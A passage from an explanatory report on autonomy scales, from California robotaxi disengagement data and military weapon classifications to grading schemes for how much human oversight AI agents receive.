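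That is a good defence of the definitions but a weaker defence of the numbers, because readers will take 0 to 5 as a ranking whatever they read in a 41-page document.

California's 2026 rules partly address Koopman's complaint about intentions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's label when it decides whether a vehicle is autonomous. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* lists manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media coverage among the evidence the DMV may use.

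### Counting disengagements

Because autonomy levels don't measure an amount, people who want to track progress have counted other things. The best-known count is of disengagements in California, which from 2014 required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report them every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over.

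Journalists usually divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, did this for the delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro:

| Nuro in California | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 210,544 | 157,561 |
| Disengagements | 103 | 244 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,044 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog thought the decline reflected badly on Nuro's technology. It may have, but moving tests to harder streets or telling drivers to take over sooner would produce the same decline.

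The figure also doesn't measure the human share. If the test driver drove one mile after each of the 244 disengagements, the human share of miles would be about 0.15%, but the driver also had to watch the car during the other 99.85%.

Comparisons between companies are worse. Suppose two companies have equally good systems, which disengage once every 1,000 miles in city centres and once every 10,000 on motorways. One does 90% of its testing in city centres and the other does 10%. The first reports about 1,100 miles per disengagement and the second about 5,300. (All these figures are invented.)

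Small counts also add noise. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise in the year to November 2020. Waymo's figure came from only 21 disengagements, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20,000 to 48,000 miles, so the gap between the two companies was not statistically meaningful.

The companies also didn't count the same events. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) criticized this inconsistency, which was partly caused by the rule itself. The rule's text covered failures and safety, but the DMV later described it as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrower reading would look much better than one that followed the broader one.

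The count may have left out remote help entirely. US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts began investigating remote assistance in February 2026. In a letter, his office cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to "disengage" the system and intervene about 30 times a day. That is more in one day than Waymo reported for all of 2020. According to the letter, the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Most likely, advising a car from an office didn't meet California's definition of a disengagement, though the operator may also have been working on cars in other states.

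The reports also covered a smaller and smaller share of the driving as companies grew. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) puts test driving at more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, but companies didn't have to report disengagements once they moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for that year, and by February 2026 its whole fleet was driving more than that every week.

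The DMV warned that disengagement reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and it has now dropped them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of new rules on 28 April. The department explained that disengagement reporting hadn't provided meaningful safety insights. In testing, companies now report a takeover only when the driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. They must also report when a driverless car gets stuck. The measures the DMV proposed in February also included crashes, miles driven, police notices of traffic violations and certain hard-braking events.

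These are better measures of safety, but they contain less information about the human share. The figures no longer include takeovers that test drivers make as a precaution, and the February list has no count of remote assistance. What counts as a malfunction is also still debatable. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist, a company might not consider that a malfunction.

### How much remote help robotaxis need

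The same amount of human help can sound different depending on how it is measured, as figures for Cruise, then owned by General Motors, showed in 2023. That November, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Cruise also told CNBC that its cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles and that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

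The figures by distance and by time are compatible. If a session lasts $s$ hours, the car averages $v$ miles an hour and sessions start every $d$ miles, then

$$\text{share of time with help}=\frac{s\,v}{d}$$

If we guess that a car averages 12 miles an hour, it takes 22.5 minutes to cover 4.5 miles. A help session that takes up 3% of that time lasts about 40 seconds.

The share of time is the better figure for staffing. At 3%, one assistant could in theory look after 33 cars. Cruise's lower ratio of 15 to 20 cars per assistant is expected, because cars sometimes need help at the same time (the same waiting problem that limits fan-out). To judge whether the cars could manage alone, the distance between sessions is more useful. If sessions started at random every 4.5 miles on average, about two thirds of five-mile rides would include at least one. This somewhat overstates how much the cars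 depended on people, because Vogt said that cars often asked for help before they were sure they needed it, and that many resolved the problem before a person had looked at it.

The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle includes operations staff who weren't advising cars, so it is more relevant to the cost of the service than to who did the driving.

According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (February 2026), about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each week drives over four million miles and provides over 400,000 rides. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, but some vehicles are parked or charging at any given time. If the moving ones average 15 miles an hour (another guess), about 1,600 are driving at any moment, or 23 per agent, which is much closer to Cruise's ratio.

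Calculating per ride avoids having to assume a speed. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 agent-hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. This is an upper limit on the help given, because agents are on duty even when no car has requested help. The figure excludes the people who clean, charge or retrieve the cars.

Senator Markey put 14 questions to seven companies, and his office found "a stunning lack of transparency" in the results (Senator Markey's office, 2026). *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the companies would not disclose how often their remote agents help. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether Waymo's 70 agents are busy all day or mostly waiting.

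The companies were more open about what their helpers are allowed to do. Waymo told Congress that its agents advise the cars and do not steer or drive them. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Hawkins reports that Tesla was the only company to say it lets remote operators control the vehicle. Under J3016, remote control alone doesn't lower the level of Tesla's cars. The level depends on whether the operators rescue cars that have already stopped safely or take over from cars that can't stop safely themselves.

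Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. The service therefore had one helper per vehicle, plus any who worked from an office.

California's new rules legally distinguish advising from driving. The DMV aligned its definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers with J3016. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence.

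### What carries over to AI agents

Several researchers have modelled scales for AI systems on the driving levels. The most useful part to borrow is probably the fallback duty. Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. If the agent meets a case it can't handle, it might pass the case to the duty manager, who has to respond within ten minutes. That resembles Level 3, and it works only if a duty manager is awake at that hour. The agent might instead issue no refund, tell the guest when to expect an answer and close the session safely, which resembles Level 4. The hotel can easily write down either arrangement before the agent starts work, and anyone investigating a mistake can check whether the hotel followed it.

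Operating conditions also carry over from driving. The statement that an agent works without supervision is much more informative if it includes the conditions, such as refunds of up to €100, on bookings made through the hotel's own website, in English or German. Under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features are expected to detect when they are about to leave their operating conditions and to refuse to operate outside them. The hotel could enforce the €100 limit in its payment software, but the agent may have to judge whether a complaint is about a refund or an injury.

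The comparison fails where it depends on driving being one stable task. Every driver has the same few duties, so J3016 can assign them precisely, and it can leave out the choice of destination because passengers make that choice. With AI agents, the choice of goals is often the part that matters most. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, people chose the targets. A scale copied from driving would leave out those choices, just as J3016 leaves out destinations, so it wouldn't count them as human work, and an agent that began choosing targets itself would stay at the same level.

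Roads are also more familiar than agents' work environments. They were designed for drivers and have markings, signs and traffic laws. An agent's environment changes whenever someone connects a new tool or another company redesigns its website. Level 5 uses the typically skilled driver as a common standard of competence, but there is no equivalent for an agent that may write software and negotiate a lease on the same day.

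Stopping is usually the safer choice for a car with a broken sensor, but it is not always safer for an AI agent. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system may leave them in a worse state than if it had continued. Somebody therefore has to work out in advance what a safe stop would be for each kind of job.

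## Autonomy levels from human-factors research and the military

The best-known early scale of automation predates SAE's levels for cars by decades. It comes from underwater robotics, where an operator on a ship can't easily steer every movement of a machine on the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Fully autonomous undersea robots were beyond the technology of the day, and they recommended adding modest computer help to remote control, with people keeping at least the higher-level planning, rather than aiming for the tenth.

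### Ten levels and four functions

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until it receives a finished decision to carry out | Decides everything |
| 2 | Lists the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
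| 6 | Selects an action, gives notice, then does it | Can stop it in time |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports afterwards | Receives the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | May ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | May hear about it |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | May hear about it |

At Level 5 the computer acts only if the operator approves, while at Level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. If the operator is away, the computer therefore goes ahead only at Level 6.

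From Level 7 upwards the person no longer chooses the action, so the human share of those choices is zero. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person finds out. The scale therefore ranks both who decides and how much the person is told, and it isn't obvious that these belong on a single scale. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. By then the descriptions had spread well beyond undersea work. Similar lists also appeared in official guidance. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of automation levels from high to low.

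Also in 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed another weakness of the ten levels, which mostly describe choosing and acting, although a computer can also help people see and understand a situation. They divided the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have its own level of automation.

Suppose a coastguard sends a drone to look for a missing kayaker. Grading it takes some stretching of the original wording, since "selecting an action" has to cover things like selecting a patch of sea to photograph:

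| Function | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The drone flies its search pattern, points the camera and reports where it has looked | 7 |
| Analysis | The software picks out the likeliest object, and the operator judges whether it is a person | 4 |
| Decision | The software lists three options: drop a raft, send a lifeboat or keep looking | 2 |
| Action | Once the operator has chosen the raft, the drone flies into position, releases it and reports | 7 |

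The average is 5, which would mean that the drone makes a proposal and waits for approval. It doesn't do that in any of the four functions.

The separate grades also help with design. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested asking how a given level would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills, then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a mistake would do. They reasoned that high automation of the first two functions is often fine if it is reliable, but that decisions with serious consequences call for more caution. For example, sending the coastguard's only lifeboat the wrong way could do much more harm than mistaking a buoy for a kayaker, which wastes only a minute.

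### Clough's trouble with unmanned aircraft

In 2002 Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a paper on unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), *Metrics, Schmetrics! How the Heck Do You Determine a UAV's Autonomy Anyway?* The laboratory was building software to make decisions in place of pilots, so Clough's team looked at how researchers assessed pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014), they settled on the OODA loop, a model of fighting in which a pilot observes, orients, decides and acts.

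*Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (2020) summarises the resulting scale. A radio-controlled drone is at Level 0. An aircraft at Level 1 carries out a pre-planned mission, and one at Level 2 can switch between several plans. The next few levels add the ability to cope with faults and unexpected events. At higher levels, aircraft coordinate and cooperate with one another.

This scale mostly measures capability, so it is reasonable for a laboratory deciding what to build next but a poor guide to the human share of the work. An aircraft that flies alone for a month without help can't score above the middle of the scale, because the upper levels require more than one aircraft. A group of aircraft that cooperate well might rank higher even if an operator approves every move.

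The top of the scale has a different problem. Clough's team described a fully autonomous aircraft as one that receives goals from people, turns them into tasks and has "authority to make all decisions". But people have already chosen the goals. If an evaluator lists that decision and weights it heavily, the human share of a "fully autonomous" mission could be more than half.

Clough also distinguished an automatic system, which does what its programmers specified, from an autonomous one, which makes choices. The distinction hasn't become standard, and Joyce (2025), in *Beyond the buzzwords*, was still urging the Australian air force to stop treating "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms.

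### Three axes that would not become one number

Clough later contributed to a much larger attempt, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began running workshops on it in 2003 with the armed forces, other agencies and contractors. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) published the results in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*.

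The group began by observing that a washing machine needs no human help during a wash, yet no one would call it highly autonomous. So they put human independence on one axis and added two more for context, mission complexity and environmental difficulty.

Human independence is close to what an evaluator of the human share wants to measure. One of its metrics is the fraction of mission time operators spend interacting with the machine. In the group's reference table, that fraction is 66–95% near the bottom of the scale, 36–65% in the middle and 6–35% further up, and it approaches zero at Level 10. Other metrics cover how much of the plan people wrote beforehand, how hard the operator has to work, and whether the operator assigns a whole mission or steers the machine.

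To score the environment, the group proposed dividing the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would be correct. In an open field, every direction is correct and the ratio is 1. If only 4 of 40 directions are safe, the ratio is 10, and if none are safe, it is infinite. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1, though the tunnel may be far harder to get through. The group therefore wanted a separate grade for how hard a correct move is to carry out.

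Combining all this was where they got stuck. They asked whether the following three machines, all with a total of 15, were really comparable:

| | Mission complexity | Environmental difficulty | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine B | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Machine C | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Machine B does a simple job almost alone, while Machine C does a hard job in an easy environment and needs more help. A buyer who knew only the total couldn't tell them apart. Huang and colleagues left open whether to use a single index, but they thought it was probably an over-simplification and greyed it out in their diagram.

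Weights were no easier. Until somebody wrote proper guidelines, a metric could have a weight of one (it applies) or zero (it doesn't). The group's own illustration of a software tool breaks this rule by giving one metric a weight of 1.2. It scores a subtask at 6 and 8 on two metrics and works out

$$\frac{6\times 1+8\times 1.2}{2}=7.8$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, gives the correct weighted average of 7.1. The error is harmless in an illustration, but it shows how a score that looks precise can depend on a detail few readers would check.

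Averaging the scores may also be a mistake. Huang and colleagues point out that a vehicle that can barely perceive its surroundings can't carry out a complex mission however good its tactics are, so the lower of the two scores is more informative than their mean. The axes also overlap, so rubble could be counted twice, once as a difficult environment and again as part of a difficult search.

Notes from an ALFUS workshop, published by NIST, describe a scheme with a separate scale from 1 to 8 for each part of the OODA loop. Managers still wanted a single number, so they could say "my vehicle is a 5". The developers resisted, and someone asked them for a shortcut.

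### The case for abandoning levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It had seen the armed services spend much time and money on competing definitions, with little result.

The board argues, in part, that a system has no single level, because it performs several functions at once, some with a person in the loop and some without, and the mixture changes during the mission, as it does with the coastguard's drone. Grading the functions separately answers half of this objection. Grading them again for each phase of the flight would answer most of the rest, but the drone would then have a dozen grades instead of one.

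The board was more worried about how the levels affected engineering. The services had turned Sheridan's descriptions into roadmaps that treated each level as a milestone toward the next. Engineers who followed such a roadmap added functions to the machine and neglected the people around it, who then had to fill the gaps. The board found it "not uncommon" for 170 people to support one combat air patrol, a standing task of keeping an unmanned aircraft over an area.

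If each of those people worked 40 hours a week and the patrol ran around the clock, about 40 of them would be on duty during each hour of flight. If an hour of the aircraft's time counted the same as an hour of a person's, the human share would be 98%, even though the aircraft is uncrewed. Autonomy was only one reason for the numbers. The services also needed 85 such orbits instead of the 20 they had expected, with wider coverage from each.

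Bradshaw and colleagues made several of the same arguments the following year in a paper on the myths of autonomous systems. They denied that autonomy has a single dimension, or that it is a separate component engineers can add to a machine. They also thought that a more capable machine needs better coordination with people, which a scale ending in "no human" hides. The board had written more bluntly that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

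The board wanted designers to stop using levels and instead divide the functions explicitly, by user and mission phase, and examine what the automation makes worse elsewhere. For example, an efficient search plan uses little computing power, but the drone may keep following it after the current has carried the kayaker out of the search area.

That is a better way to design a drone than aiming for Level 6, but it is less useful for comparing many drones, because it produces a set of descriptions. This may be why the recommendation only half succeeded. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, presented the board's framework to industry as the department's starting point. But the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), by its chief scientist Mica Endsley, still referred to "increased levels of autonomy". A briefing on the Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) argued that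 the Air Force needed a new framework with autonomy levels, since ALFUS didn't specifically address aircraft. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) gave spacecraft engineers their own scale.

### Do levels predict how people perform?

Endsley, a human-factors researcher, later defended levels, arguing that designers have to decide how much a system will do and what the operator will still do, whether or not they assign the choice a number. On this view, the level is one of several important design decisions, and experiments can show its usual effects.

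The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, who combined 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each by its degree, which rises when the computer does more within a function and also when it moves on from gathering information towards deciding and acting. As the degree rose:

| Outcome | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | Clearly better |
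| Workload while the automation worked | Lower, but the pattern was weaker |
| Performance after the automation failed | Worse |
| Awareness of the situation | Worse |

The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the coastguard's case, the software would go from highlighting an object in the water to choosing the raft. Somebody who still has to choose must keep track of what is going on, and so has a better chance of taking over when the software fails.

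The trade-off can be put as a break-even point. If automation saves $g$ minutes on a job when it works and costs $l$ minutes when it fails, it saves time on average only while the failure rate is below

$$f=\frac{g}{g+l}$$

Suppose that choosing the response automatically saves two minutes, but a failure costs an hour because the operator has lost track of the search. The automation then has to fail in fewer than 3.2% of searches. If the operator had stayed aware and could recover in 20 minutes, it could fail in up to 9.1%. (The minutes are invented, and in a rescue an average number of minutes isn't the only thing that matters.)

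Onnasch and colleagues summarised the results by statistical significance, which is good evidence of an effect's direction but poor evidence of its size. The findings may also apply less well outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected trade-offs when they studied operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms, and they have questioned whether designers should use models based on levels at all.

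Another researcher, David Kaber, replied in defence of improving the models. But in their response, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of his criticism of the evidence. They also agree that researchers should move away from constrained, artificial tasks, and that results depend on more than how a person processes information. A control-room crew has colleagues, procedures and years of training, while a volunteer in an experiment may have had an hour's practice.

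The meta-analysis is a reason to interpret a low human share cautiously, even if the effects are smaller in real work. A low share on an ordinary day shows that the person wasn't needed that day, but not whether they could take over when something goes wrong.

### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by what an operator does once the weapon is active, and above all by who selects the target, rather than ranking them on a scale of autonomy levels.

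| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; the weapon may home in on the target alone | A guided missile fired at a chosen ship |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
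| Autonomous, without such supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing | A drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it |

(The directive treats the supervised weapons as a subset of the autonomous ones.)

After launch, the human share of time can be zero for both the missile and the radar-hunting drone. They are in different categories because of one decision, which may have taken the operator a few seconds. The directive is therefore a kind of decision measure that gives nearly all the weight to selecting the target.

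A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if its software finds and ranks possible targets, provided that the operator controls which ones are selected. This allows automation up to Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The classification therefore depends on the operator's approval being a real choice, which automation bias can undermine.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define which levels are appropriate. US officials have explained that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and don't have to control it manually.

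The directive also does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reports that the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* stressed this point about the 2012 version. Most of these weapons need a special review by senior officials before development and another before use. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Phalanx gun is the usual example. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that land-based versions in Iraq had made more than 100 intercepts by 2010.

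### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want a stricter test, which they usually call meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase in 2013. There is no agreed definition, but in 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed what such control would require. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. Somebody has to be able to judge and intervene in time, and to be held accountable for the result.

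In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use.

Limits on time and area affect how much a commander can know about what a weapon will strike, which the Pentagon's categories leave out. Suppose one commander sends the radar-hunting drone over 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes, having checked that the only radar there belongs to the enemy. Another sends it over 500 square kilometres for three days. Both drones are autonomous weapons under the directive, and in both cases a person made one decision. Multiplying area by time gives 1.3 square-kilometre-hours for the first drone and 36,000 for the second. The first commander has practically chosen the target, while the second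 can't know what the drone will find, since a hospital's generator or a civilian ship's radar may turn up on the second day.

The directive's defenders can reply that the word "appropriate" covers this, since a good reviewer would treat the two missions very differently. The directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. However, an outsider can't check whether somebody's judgment was appropriate in the way they could check whether a drone stayed within 4 square kilometres.

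### What "fully autonomous" meant in 2026

The directive has no category called "fully autonomous", and people use the term to mean different things. By 2014 a manufacturer was describing the Predator B drone as able to fly "fully autonomous", referring to the flying itself. The Pentagon, referring to the whole operation, maintained that all its unmanned systems were remotely operated, apart from brief exceptions such as a lost radio link.

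The ambiguity mattered more in February 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over military use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. Amodei did not object to partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, although its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. When Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

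On paper, both sides opposed roughly the same kind of weapon. The dispute was largely about whether a supplier could write the limit into a contract, but the wording would have mattered as soon as anybody applied it. Under the directive, a gun that selects and engages its own targets while an operator watches, ready to stop it, is autonomous. It only partly fits Amodei's description, because it automates selection and engagement but keeps a person in the loop. It doesn't fit Parnell's phrase, because it doesn't operate without human involvement. Read literally, that phrase excludes hardly any weapon, since a person has to switch the weapon on.

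OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. Under the terms it published, the department won't use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The terms cite the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, which was evidently still the department's policy in early 2026. That edition requires appropriate human judgment but allows weapons that select their own targets once they have passed review. The clause may therefore add little to the department's own policy, which the department can change. OpenAI also pointed to a technical limit, which an outsider could at least check. Its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a weapon that has to work without a radio link needs its software on board.

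An article on the defence website War on the Rocks discusses where to set limits for AI agents that help to fly combat aircraft. It considers amending the directive but concludes that limits for individual subsystems would be too detailed for that document. It favours a manual for each kind of mission that classifies the tasks people give to agents according to the risks those tasks create. ALFUS could help with the classification, but the grades would apply to tasks rather than machines.

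## Autonomy levels for AI systems

Since 2023, researchers have published several autonomy scales for AI systems, many of which copy the form of the SAE levels for cars. Most have five or six numbered levels, but they grade different things, so the same agent can be at the top of one scale and in the middle of another.

### What each scale grades

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by the role their design leaves to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

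Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an earlier scale in 2023, in a paper on levels of artificial general intelligence. They grade capability separately from autonomy, by how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Their autonomy levels run from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. They argue that greater capability makes the higher autonomy levels possible, but people may still choose lower ones.

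"Consultant" refers to the AI on Morris and colleagues' scale, where it is one level below collaborator, but to the user on the five-role scale, where it is one level above collaborator.

Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford grade tasks instead of agents. Their Human Agency Scale (2025) runs from H1, where an AI agent can do the task alone, to H5, where it needs continuous human involvement. The researchers asked workers how much involvement they wanted in their own tasks and asked AI experts how much those tasks needed. Workers often wanted more than the experts thought necessary, so anyone quoting a grade should say which group gave it.

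Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) describe an agent by a profile rather than a single level. The profile covers its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. A spam filter would score high on autonomy, because it sorts every message without human approval, and low on most of the other dimensions. Lassiter and Bent also treat autonomy as one of several dimensions, but their other four differ from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

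*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores AI agents for impact and oversight based on their code, without running them.

None of these directly grades how much of the work the AI does, as Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale tries to.

### Assigning a user role

To place an agent on the five-role scale, an evaluator looks at what the user can do and what the agent does without them:

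| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request and leaves the planning to the user | The user calls for or approves each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand work to the other, and both can see progress |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback |
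| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | Everything | An emergency off switch |

A few details distinguish adjacent levels. At L2 the user can edit the agent's work or take it over, while at L3 they can only ask for changes. Before writing a report, an L3 agent asks what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it. At L5 the user can stop the agent but can't redirect it.

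*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes a test called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it is L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If not, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent passes. For example, an agent that succeeds 55% of the time alone, 72% with approvals and 86% with advice would be L5 at a threshold of 50%, L4 at 70% and L3 at 80%.

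The scale depends on separating autonomy from capability, but this test partly mixes the two because it measures how much help an agent needs. An agent that cannot accept help is L5 by design, but if it succeeds only half the time, it will fail an 80% threshold in every round and never receive a level from the test. The table is better for describing a product, and the test is better for planning how much supervision to provide.

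### Grading an agent from its code

Cihon and colleagues tried their method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents. A rater searches the code for a handful of settings and grades five attributes:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | A container (a sealed-off part of the computer) with limited internet access | A container with web access | Runs directly on the computer |
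| Orchestration | Agents act in a fixed order | Flexible, with a cap on the number of turns | No cap |
| Human in the loop | Agents consult the user at every step | Agents ask the user when to stop, or only some agents ask | Agents never ask |
| Observability | A dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Actions and environment determine the agent's impact, and the other three attributes determine how well people can oversee it.

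Three researchers graded ten applications this way. Eight could run any code, seven could run it outside a container, and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept at least some logs. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a container. The people who choose a framework's defaults therefore have a lot of influence over how autonomous other people's agents are.

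The raters' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.64 overall. It was highest for orchestration (0.67) and lowest for actions (0.30). The low agreement on actions matters because what an agent can do largely determines how much damage it can cause. Developers often add tools, and a rater can miss them. Kappa also tends to be low when most items get the same grade, as they did here, so the raters may have agreed more often than 0.30 suggests.

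Inspecting an agent's code is a cheap and safe way to assess its autonomy because nobody has to run the agent. But inspection can't show what users do, and it can overstate human oversight when one agent talks to a person while many others work under it without asking anyone.

### One software job on three scales

Suppose a theatre wants its ticket website to accept gift vouchers. The manager describes the job in a paragraph. A coordinating agent divides the work among a coding agent, a testing agent and a reviewing agent, and it can start more agents if there is too much work for these three. The agents can run any code inside a container with web access, and can exchange at most 40 rounds of messages. They keep logs that only a programmer would understand. The manager hears from the agents once, when the coordinating agent asks for permission to put the new version online.

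The third scale, from *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026), grades an agent's authority. An agent at AL0 is a passive tool, and one at AL1 only makes suggestions. At AL2 it carries out tasks that others assign. At AL3 it can also split tasks up and start new ones, and at AL4 it can change the team and the way it works.

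| | User's role | Coordinating agent's authority | Code inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job as described | L4 | AL4 | Higher for actions, middle for the rest |
| The manager can only watch or switch the agents off | L5 | AL4 | Human in the loop becomes "higher" |
| The coordinating agent can't start more agents | L4 | AL3 | No change |
| The code runs directly on the box office's computer | L4 | AL4 | Environment becomes "higher" |

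The coordinating agent is already at the top of the authority scale, while its user is still an approver. A strict rater might choose AL3, because at AL4 Hasan and colleagues expect people only to supervise, and the manager still approves the release. The last row's change is probably the most dangerous, since the box office's computer holds customers' details, but the change affects only the code inspection.

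Each agent also has its own level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows an agent's user to be another AI. The coding agent is L2 because its user, the coordinating agent, edits the code and sometimes takes over. No person interacts with the coding agent, so a low level in a system with several agents is not evidence that people are involved.

An agent's autonomy level can also change during a job. Hasan and colleagues analysed a tool in which AI agents write and rank software requirements. The developer and tester agents are at AL1 when they only comment while another agent writes the requirements. They move up to AL2 when they produce their own rankings.

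### Whether one label fits a workflow

The best available evidence on this comes from the development of a small language model at two research institutes in China. The ZGCM Team (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, asked nine core contributors to grade 11 kinds of task according to how much autonomy AI had in them. At L1, AI helps with individual steps. At L2 it follows procedures that people have specified, and at L3 it adapts routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4 it plans and iterates alone within objectives that people set, and at L5 it chooses the objectives as well. These are the numbers of contributors who gave each grade for five of the tasks, along with the level the team finally assigned:

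| Task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture design | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Data cleaning | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Experimentation and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |

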